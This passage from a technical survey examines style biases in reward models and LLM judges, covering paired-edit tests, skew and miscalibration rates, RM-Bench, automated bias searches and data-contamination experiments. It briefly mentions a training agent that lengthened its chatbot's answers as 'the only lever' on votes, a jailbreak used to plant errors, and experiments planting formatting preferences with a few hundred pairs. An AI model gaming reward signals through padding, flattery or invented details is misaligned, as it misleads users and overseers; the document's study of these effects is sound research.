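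When the regression didn't include a rating for each model, the figure for bold rose from +11.0% to +29.1%, and the figure for variety rose from +16.8% to +32.3%. The lower figures are better suited to ranking models because they separate the effect of bold from the strength of the models that use it. But a reward model's input doesn't include which language model wrote an answer, so the reward model can learn the whole association, including the part that comes from strong models using more bold. The higher figures are closer to what it would learn from data like these, so they may be more useful than the rankings to a developer auditing preference data.

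### Why a coefficient is not a preference

An audit of the labels in the worked example would show that the answer with a list won 78% of the pairs in which only one answer had a list, though no annotator cared about lists. Style control wouldn't help if both language models made errors equally often, because their ratings would then be equal and the list term would absorb the whole association. These methods measure how well a feature predicts the label, not how much anyone likes the feature.

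Length is especially hard to interpret. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. In a more extreme case from RSI Arena, the chatbot with the 61-token median came last in the first round, and 21% of its answers were shorter than 150 characters. By the second round its median had grown to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating had risen 172 points relative to NVIDIA's chatbot. Its longer answers may have been more complete, or a single length coefficient may not capture how much people dislike very short ones. The votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. One of the training agents still concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its chatbot's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses.

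Correlated features cause a separate problem. When lists, bold and length usually occur together, the regression divides one association among them, and the division depends on which features the analyst included. The +1.7% for lists in the French data means that lists predict little after controlling for the answers' length, bold text and linguistic features, so voters may still care about lists. In the extreme case, if one model always used lists and every other model never did, no regression on those votes could separate the effect of lists from the quality of the model.

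The 2024 length coefficient also suggests how much real quality style control could remove. If one model's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than another's, style control reduces the gap between their ratings by about 43 points, whether the extra text explains the answer or pads it out. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusted rankings agree better with tests of capability, and found no evidence that they do. Across 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they used, but every difference was compatible with zero. They recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right.

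There is some evidence on the other side. Wang and colleagues trained preference models of increasing size on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, using readers' votes as labels. With more data, the models got better at spotting planted errors, but not at predicting subjective preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming more neutral about style, which some of the subjective test sets reward. If so, arena votes partly reflect something other than whether an answer is sound. But Stack Exchange voters may also want different things than people who chat with a language model do, which would produce a similar gap even if style misled neither group.

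Observational figures are enough to show that a dataset gives a reward model an incentive to score lists higher, or that a leaderboard is sensitive to formatting. Paired edits are needed to show that adding a list to an otherwise unchanged answer would win it more votes, that longer answers score better because of padding rather than substance, or that a reward model gives a feature more weight than people do.

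The two kinds of evidence differ widely on jargon. In the Skywork audit, the answer with jargon won slightly more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write versions of the same answer with more and less technical language, the majority of human readers preferred the version with more jargon only about 21% of the time. The questions and readers were different, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a plausible explanation is that jargon in the training pairs often came with more expert answers, and that readers didn't want it for its own sake.

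## Testing a reward model with paired edits

The hard part of making a paired edit is changing only the feature being tested. A test needs hundreds of these edits, so developers usually have a language model write them, but language models also make changes they weren't asked for. A model asked for a list may also fix the spelling, smooth a clumsy sentence and drop a caveat. If the score then goes up, the increase may be due entirely to those other changes.

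### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction in *RATE*. The rewriter first adds the feature, then removes it, and the developer compares the two rewritten versions with each other instead of with the original. If the rewriter fixes spelling on every pass, both versions have clean spelling, so the fix doesn't affect the comparison.

Write Re(y, 1) for answer y rewritten to have the feature, and Re(y, 0) for y rewritten to lack it. For an answer that starts without the feature, the estimated effect on the score is

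$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

If an answer starts with the feature, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. It helps to average the results for these answers separately from those for answers that started without the feature, because adding a list to prose may not have the same effect as removing a list that was already there.

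To check the method, Reber and colleagues used a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. One such review, with 30% of its words misspelled, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the spelling unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o then restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests it has no effect, which is surely right. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as typos became more frequent, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

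The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they are the same in both rewriting directions and add to the score separately from the feature. The first condition can easily fail for length, because a rewriter may add a fact when told to lengthen an answer and then cut that fact when told to shorten it.

A second rewriting pass can't repair some errors made in the first. In one published sample, GPT-4o was told to make a reply more positive. The reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", and GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of the Task Rabbit service. Both rewrites in the pair are therefore explanations, and the pair can't be used to study clarifying questions. Reading a few dozen pairs will catch most failures of this kind. Two rewriting passes over 25,000 reviews cost about $60 in 2024.

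The correction also matters for real reward models. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they used double rewrites than when they compared the long and short answers in a dataset.

### The procedure and its two rates

Bharadwaj and colleagues combined these pairs with human judgements. With one check added, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose prompts on which the feature could plausibly appear. A test for flattery, for example, needs users who state an opinion.
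2. Have a language model rewrite an answer to each prompt so that it has more of the feature.
3. Have it rewrite that version to take the feature out. The outputs of steps 2 and 3 are the pair.
4. Read a sample and discard pairs in which the facts changed, before looking at any scores.
5. Score both versions with the reward model.
6. Show the same pairs to several people, in random order and without naming the feature, and record which version the majority prefers.

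Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version in pair $i$. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most readers preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 if they preferred the other. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

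The human skew rate is the average of $h_i$.

A reward model's skew should generally match the human skew, even if that means favoring one style over another. If readers prefer the list in 80 of 100 pairs, a reward model that picks the list in only 50 must disagree with them on at least 30. More generally, miscalibration is always at least the gap between the model's skew and the human skew. The exception is when the developer has decided, for reasons like those in the second section, that readers' taste is not the target.

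A reward model can match the human rate and still disagree with readers on individual pairs. If both pick the list half of the time, they could agree on every pair or on none. A useful baseline is the miscalibration expected if the two sets of choices were independent, which is $s(1-h) + h(1-s)$ for model skew $s$ and human skew $h$.

Neither rate reflects the size of the score gap. A lead of 0.01 points counts the same as a lead of 3, although only the second could make up for a serious error. The report should therefore also include the average gap.

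### Five features, seven models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and echoing their language) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 prompts for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, these were real questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions containing an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

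GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and three people judged each pair. Most were paid online workers in the United States and Britain, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those needed expertise. They tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

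| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | At least 26% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below human | About 50% | About 41% |

(The figure for length is the gap between the two skews, which is the least the miscalibration could be.)

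The results for jargon show why a skew of 50% is a poor target. The reward models came close to 50%, but they still chose jargon far more often than readers did. If the models' choices had been unrelated to the readers', miscalibration would have been about 49%. It was over 50%, so the models were no better than chance at predicting which jargon readers would accept.

The result for lists looks much better, and a developer who saw only the 89.5% figure would probably have tried to correct a preference that readers share. But readers and reward models each pick the list about nine times in ten, so even unrelated choices would conflict in only about 19% of pairs, not much more than the 15% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. There is therefore good evidence that the reward models prefer lists about as often as readers do, but little evidence that they prefer them in the same pairs.

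Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with which version was preferred. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for the human ones. Taken together, the reward models favoured these features, while people mildly disliked them.

The LLM judges differed most from readers on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models did not favor sycophantic versions more than people did, so a team that replaces its reward model with a judge may swap one set of preferences for another.

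These numbers are less reliable than they look, partly because the readers often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two thirds, so it can't go below 67%. For length it was 72%, so all three readers agreed on only about one pair in six. With so many two-to-one splits, another three readers would often have reversed the label, and even an excellent reward model would have shown some miscalibration. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, at 86%.

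The edits had problems too. The length instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is impossible. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also adds "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels, so some of the readers' dislike of length may be dislike of jargon. The printed instruction for removing list structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. That's probably a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the result for lists doesn't mean much.

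Finally, all four reward models were trained on the same Skywork data, so testing them is closer to repeating one test than to running four separate ones. The models are also fairly old by now, but in 2026 Fein and colleagues still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models.

### How far 100 pairs go

A rate $p$ measured on $N$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With 100 pairs and a rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±10 points. A measured rate of 57% could therefore reflect a true rate between 47% and 67%, so it doesn't establish that the reward model tends to score the version with the feature higher. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points takes about 385 pairs, and ±3 points takes nearly 1,100.

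After Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and split votes, between 85 and 98 pairs remained for each feature. The human skew of 33.7% for length comes from 89 pairs and has a confidence interval of roughly 24% to 44%. Adding more reward models doesn't improve precision much, because each one scores the same pairs. But the 26-point difference between readers and reward models is too big to be sampling error. Even if the two figures came from separate sets of 89 pairs, the interval for the difference would run from about 12 to 41 points.

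Developers can easily misread smaller differences. Suppose a developer corrects a reward model and its skew falls from 60% to 52%. If the two measurements used different sets of 100 pairs, the 8-point drop has a margin of ±14 points and could easily be noise. If they used the same 100 pairs, only the pairs where the model's choice changed matter. If ten switched away from the feature and two switched towards it, the interval for the drop is about 1 to 15 points, which is some evidence that the correction worked. It is therefore better to measure changes on one fixed set of pairs, as long as nobody trains on it.

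### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

A paired edit that keeps the content constant can show that a list raises the score, but not whether the increase is enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and a wrong answer.

In most cases GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model can't do well just by recognising the style of a stronger language model. For chat, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. In the safety part, the correct answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply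 if it only sounds alarming.

GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In chat, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens respectively. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
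|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard cells, the wrong answer is more polished than the correct one. A reward model can rank these pairs correctly only if it subtracts more for the error than it adds for the polish. For example, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's.

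A low hard score on its own could mean that the reward model can't spot errors. Comparing it with the normal and easy scores separates that problem from the influence of style, because all three use the same prompts and errors. If style had no effect, the three scores would be about equal.

| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
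| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. It chose the correct answer three times in four when both answers had the same style, but less than half the time in the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer was more polished. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code. The SOLAR model scored far higher than Skywork on hard comparisons, but its accuracy was lower when the correct answer was the polished one. It seems to prefer plain answers, which is also a style preference. A developer who picks a reward model by hard accuracy alone could end up with one that penalises useful detail.

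The grid isn't a clean paired edit, because a 40-token summary of a 350-token answer loses content as well as length, and nobody rewrote the summaries back to full length. The cells that differ only in Markdown come closer to isolating style. There is some sign that the hard score matters in practice. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and the policies that other researchers had trained on them with PPO. The reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat tended to have policies whose results depended less on style, though four models is a very small sample.

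More recent hard scores are not impressive. In September 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, reported them for five open reward models before applying any correction:

| Reward model | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% |

The five reward models average 52.5%, just above chance. Subtracting the 2024 scores from these wouldn't measure progress, because InternLM2-7B and RM-Mistral-7B scored 45.1% and 34.9% in 2024, and the same models score 10 and 13 points higher here. The most likely explanation is that the two groups averaged over the four subjects differently. None of the five has more than 8 billion parameters, so larger reward models may do better.

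### Searching for preferences nobody suspected

Every test described so far requires the developer to name a feature first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tried to automate that step in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy wrote 20 prompt topics, generated prompts for each, and collected answers from several language models, along with each answer's score. A language model then proposed features that seemed more common among the high-scoring answers. The researchers did not tell it they were looking for biases, because it might have repeated the well-known ones. For each proposed feature, a rewriter produced one version of an answer with the feature and one without. The system kept a feature if the reward model scored the versions with it higher but Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing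 in for human readers, preferred them less than half the time. Another language model wrote variations on the remaining features, and the cycle repeated.

A search through many candidates will produce some false positives, so the last stages were stricter. Three rewriters from different companies made new pairs on prompts the search hadn't used, and each feature had to pass a significance test corrected for the number of candidates. Seventeen features in 7 of the 20 topics passed. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of them were still significant for both the reward model and the judge.

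The oddest preference was for three spaces between words, which appeared on questions asking the assistant's opinion about politics. A developer probably wouldn't think to test for that. The search started from a typo in one of the sampled answers and tried spelling mistakes, then repeated words, both of which lowered the score, and then extra spacing, which raised it. The search also found a preference for an opening sentence claiming to offer objective analysis free of political bias.

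A more worrying preference appeared in questions about events that never happened. The search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader preference, so they tested invented but plausible details of any kind. Adding these raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. A 2.52-point lead corresponds to a predicted 93% chance of being preferred and is twice the bonus for lists in the worked example. A feature that a search reports may be a narrow case of a broader preference, so it's worth following up by hand.

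The method can only propose features that appear in the sampled answers. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known preferences in a reward model, the first stage found them best when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it. It often missed features that nearly all or nearly none of the answers had. The method could therefore miss a preference for something the policy doesn't yet write until training makes it common. Later rounds of variation may help, as they did with the spaces. The search also found nothing for 13 topics, which is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

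*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's individual scores. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and proposes a behaviour that made the difference. To test the proposal, a rewriter adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. He, Wu and colleagues then used DPO to train the explainer towards proposals that passed.

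This check uses single rewrites, so it is open to the error that Reber and colleagues corrected. Requiring success in both directions gives some protection, because a rewriter that improves every text would make the first half of the check easier for a proposal to pass and the second half harder.

On one reward model, 48% of proposals from the best of the trained explainers passed both halves of the check, compared with 36% from GPT-4o without this training. On two others, 38% to 45% of the trained explainers' proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If edits moved scores up and down at random, a quarter would pass. The training helps, but most explanations still fail, so an explanation that hasn't been checked is unreliable.

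He and colleagues identified six suspect preferences from only 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. The reward model appeared to favour padding, more formal wording, repeating the user's details, mentioning side topics, more decisive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty. In their example of the last preference, an edit to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy" adds a claim of 80–90% confidence that is not in the prompt.

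A separate summary of the same reward model's preferences included some that look healthy, such as answering the question directly and breaking a procedure into steps. A language model, GPT-5.5, helped judge which preferences were good and which were bad. Neither this search nor the one by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured a human skew rate, and that omission matters most for borderline cases. For example, readers might well dislike an invented confidence range and welcome a real one, but a developer won't know until people have judged both.

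## Formatting and length

Formatting suits paired edits better than most style features. A short script can delete the asterisks around a bold phrase without changing any words, which avoids the unrelated changes a rewriter might make, such as fixing the spelling. Length is least suited to paired edits because nobody can make an answer longer without adding something to it.

### Removing one pattern at a time

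In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had seven small open language models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena. They selected answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and made a second version of each with the pattern removed. Seven other models then chose between the two versions, with 200 pairs for each pattern and a tie counting as half a win. The table shows the share of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the pattern.

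| Model | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model combining several scores | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
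| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Bradley–Terry reward model | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| Zephyr | Policy trained with DPO | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% |

Four of the seven reward models preferred bold text in over 95% of pairs, while the preference rate for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. With 200 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so ArmoRM shows no sign of a preference for or against lists.

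Zhang and colleagues take 50% as the rate for an unbiased model. But no people judged these pairs, and readers may share some of the preferences, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found for lists (a miscalibration rate of about 15%). A rate of 97% for bold could be partly justified, since a language model added the bold text, perhaps in sensible places. The emoji results are harder to defend, since rates of 15% and 97% can't both be close to what readers want.

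Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets. In Chatbot Arena votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot test judged by GPT-4, the difference was 36%. They conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis.

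The comparison is loose, because the people and GPT-4 were judging different answers to different prompts. In another dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded answers on specific qualities such as truthfulness, and the preferred answers were only 13% longer. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that people leaned towards longer answers slightly more than LLM judges did. In the French votes, people's response to emojis depended on the type of request. An extra standard deviation of emojis went with 11.5% higher odds of winning on writing requests and almost no change on requests for explanations.

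A reward model's preferences don't always follow its training data. In FsfairX's training data, 15.4% of preferred answers and 15.9% of rejected answers contained exclamation marks, and FsfairX tends to score the version of an answer without them higher. Exclamation marks were also rarer in the preferred answers in Zephyr's training data, but Zephyr scored the version with them higher 72% of the time. The training-data shares cover whole datasets, so the effect of exclamation marks may be mixed up with other differences between the answers.

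### A few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference. They started with UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer clearly outscored the other, and deleted every pair containing the pattern. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a new reward model on each mixture, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on the same kind of paired edits as before.

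| Share of biased pairs added | Preference for bold, after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The starting dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500.

So few pairs are enough because nothing else in the data contradicts them. Suppose that $f$ pairs favour the answer with bold, $a$ pairs favour the answer without it, and nothing else helps to predict those labels. As in the earlier example with lists, the weight on bold that minimises the loss is

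$$w = \ln\frac{f}{a}.$$

Pairs without bold do not appear in this formula, so their number makes no difference. Because $a$ was zero in the experiment, no finite weight was high enough, and the weight kept rising until training ended. Zhang and colleagues trained on batches of 128 pairs, of which 0.7% were biased, so about one biased pair per batch pushed the weight up.

Suppose the data had also included 5,000 ordinary pairs that differed in bold, with the bold answer winning half of them. Adding 500 biased pairs would then give bold a weight of ln(3,000/2,500), or about 0.18, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Deleting every formatted answer therefore also removes evidence that could limit the preference.

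The reward model probably doesn't have to learn to recognise formatting either. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that internal features that respond to formatting, including one for the markers around bold text, sit in the early layers of reward models and transfer well between them. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also found that the neurons whose activity best tracks length, bold and similar features are mostly in early layers. If a detector for bold already exists, a few hundred pairs only have to change how much the score depends on it. This explanation fits the contamination results, though nobody has tested it on them.

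Policies that Zhang and colleagues later trained with DPO and PPO used more bold text and lists, so the score gaps behind the 88% rate were large enough to affect training, even though very small gaps could produce the same rate.

In practice, the danger comes from formatting that is rare in most of the data but common in one small source. A developer who adds a few hundred synthetic pairs to teach a reward model something unrelated could also teach it to prefer whatever formatting the preferred answers happen to share. The pattern would look harmless as a share of the whole dataset, but counting it separately in each source would reveal the problem.

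### Measurements from 2026

Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label a new preference dataset. They took five answers from a single language model to each of about 60,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They then counted how often the higher-scoring answer had more of each feature, ignoring ties.

| Feature | GRM (2B) | FsfairX | INF-ORM (70B) |
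|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 65.3% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 67.6% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Paragraph breaks | 55.9% | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Length | 54.9% | 63.2% | 50.8% |

FsfairX was also in the 2024 test, where it scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of paired edits and the version with exclamation marks higher in 28.5%. Here the figures are 67% and 52%, probably closer to 50% because these answers also differ in content, which often decides the score. A policy would train on these pairs, so they are a better guide than paired edits to what it would learn from the labels.

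A standard benchmark can miss the problem. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, FsfairX picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was the longer one and 78% when it was the shorter one. For INF-ORM, which had the top score on that benchmark in December 2025, the figures were 97% and 96%. A developer who stopped there would conclude that INF-ORM had no trouble with length. But on RM-Bench, which pits plain correct answers against polished wrong ones, the same model did much worse:

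| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 41.0 points |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 points |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 40.4 points |

The 70-billion-parameter model does better than the 2-billion-parameter one in every column, but the gap between easy and hard comparisons is almost the same for both. The larger model seems to be better at spotting errors and about as sensitive to style. Three models are too few to show whether size helps in general, but these results give little reason to expect a larger reward model alone to fix the problem.

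Liu and colleagues break down the hard scores by subject in the *BIASREDUCER* paper. The average was 52.5% overall, 84.7% for safety, 40.9% for mathematics, 32.4% for code and 26.1% for chat. In chat, then, a more polished wrong answer scored higher than a plainer correct one about three times in four.

They also built a test from 1,000 pairs of answers with real Arena votes. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but the voter chose the shorter one. The reward models agreed with the voter in 20% to 51% of pairs, with an average of 33%.

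This result is weaker evidence against the reward models than it seems, because the test includes only votes for the shorter answer. If 60% of people preferred the longer answer in every pair, all of those votes would be minority votes, and a reward model that always matched the majority would score zero. Real votes are not that uniform, but some of these must be minority votes. A matching set in which voters chose the longer answer would help in interpreting the scores. The difference between models is more informative, since they all scored the same pairs. InternLM2-7B agreed with the voters 51% of the time and RM-Mistral-7B only 20%.

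All of these are open models, and most date from 2024. The reward models behind commercial chatbots may behave differently.

### Length and information

Arena voters tend to choose longer answers, but when Bharadwaj and colleagues artificially lengthened answers, readers chose the longer version only about a third of the time. This is probably because longer arena answers often contain more of what people want, while artificially lengthened ones often don't.

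*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a version of this argument for LLM judges. Its experiment compared answers from a language model prompted to be concise, prompted to be detailed, or given neither instruction. The detailed answers won most often and the concise ones least often. The paper attributes this to "information mass", which it measures with conditional entropy, roughly how much of an answer's text is hard to predict from the prompt. However, asking for more detail increases both length and information, so a judge that simply preferred long answers would produce the same ranking.

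Separating the two would take four versions of each answer:

| | 40 words | 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| Three facts | Concise | Padded |
| Nine facts | Dense | Detailed |

A reward model that scores the padded version above the concise one is rewarding length without information. If it scores the detailed version above the padded one, it is rewarding information, since the two are the same length. None of the studies described here tests all four combinations of length and information. Doing so would show whether a reward model responds mostly to length or to information, although the test would be imperfect because padding makes an answer repetitive and packing nine facts into 40 words makes it hard to read.

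Rewarding information is safer than rewarding length, but the extra information may be false. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about images often prefer the more informative answer even when it's wrong. The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the original test pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

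*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but tended to score lower on the safety-critical qualities the study graded.

A reward model can favour longer answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are shorter on average. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a standard reward model on the Skywork pairs. The preferred texts averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including prompts. On RM-Bench, the model's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.53.

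Li and colleagues conclude that the standard training objective itself tends to make reward models learn such shortcuts, but other explanations are possible. A few very long rejected answers could raise the average length of rejected answers even if the longer answer won most pairs. The preference could also have come from the base model, or from features that correlate with both length and quality. The short answers in RM-Bench leave out content, so a reward model that rewarded completeness would also show a positive correlation between length and reward there.

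In the French votes, extra length mattered most among short answers, but Zilinskas and colleagues found that vocabulary variety mattered more among long ones. An extra standard deviation of variety was associated with 16.5% higher odds of winning among answers above the median length of 691 tokens, and 4.5% higher odds among shorter answers. If variety is a proxy for specific content, this pattern would fit readers who want an answer to be complete first and specific second. *PARIKSHA* also found that the preference for longer answers weakened once the difference in length passed 100 words, although its answers were at most 300 words long and the longest may have contained gibberish.

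### When formatting helps the reader

None of this work tests whether formatting helps people understand an answer. Testing this would require giving readers the same content with and without formatting, then asking them questions about it or timing how long they take to find a fact. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed, but it would measure only preference if readers only voted on the answers. The discussion below relies on votes and on reasoning about particular cases.

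The votes are at least consistent with formatting helping people navigate an explanation. Lists were associated with 14.4% higher odds of winning on requests for explanations, the only task for which the interval excluded zero. On requests for a list or table, the estimate was slightly negative and its interval included zero, perhaps because both answers usually had one. Headers, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shinoda and colleagues measured, had their highest estimate there (+16.9%), followed by requests for ideas (+13.3%). Zilinskas and colleagues found no reliable evidence that these features reinforce each other, for example that bold counts for more in an answer that also has headers.

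Bullet points can do harm when the connections between points matter more than the points themselves. For example, an argument might read, "Rents rose because too few homes were built, and too few were built because the land near the stations was reserved for offices. A tax on landlords would therefore do little." As bullets, it might become "rising rents", "too few homes", "land reserved for offices" and "limited effect of a landlord tax". The bullets are easier to scan, but a reader can no longer tell that each problem caused the one before it, or why the tax wouldn't work. A paired edit that turns prose into a list should therefore keep words such as "because" and "therefore". Otherwise the test can't separate a preference for prose from a justified preference for the version that still contains the argument.

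Formatting can also hide an error. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX scored two answers about why leaves change colour. It gave the longer answer, which had bold phrases and an invented "autumn hormone", 0.016 points more than the short, plain, correct one. That difference is enough for best-of-n selection to return the wrong answer.

Formatting is easiest to judge when the user requests a format, because the user has already said what would help. For example, Markdown asterisks don't help someone who asks for plain text to paste into an email. A developer can test whether a reward model accounts for such requests by scoring a plain answer and its Markdown version under two prompts, one that requests plain text and one that doesn't mention formatting. The plain version should score higher under the first prompt, regardless of which scores higher under the second. If the gap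 between the two scores is nearly the same under both prompts, the request has little effect on the reward model's scoring.

The closest thing to an experiment on this is a set of PPO runs by Li and colleagues. They evaluated the trained policies on IFEval, a test of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a number of bullet points. One policy scored 72.8% before training, 70.1% after training on a standard reward model, and 78.0% after training on a reward model corrected for length. A second policy scored 44.9%, 45.1% and 52.3%, in the same order.

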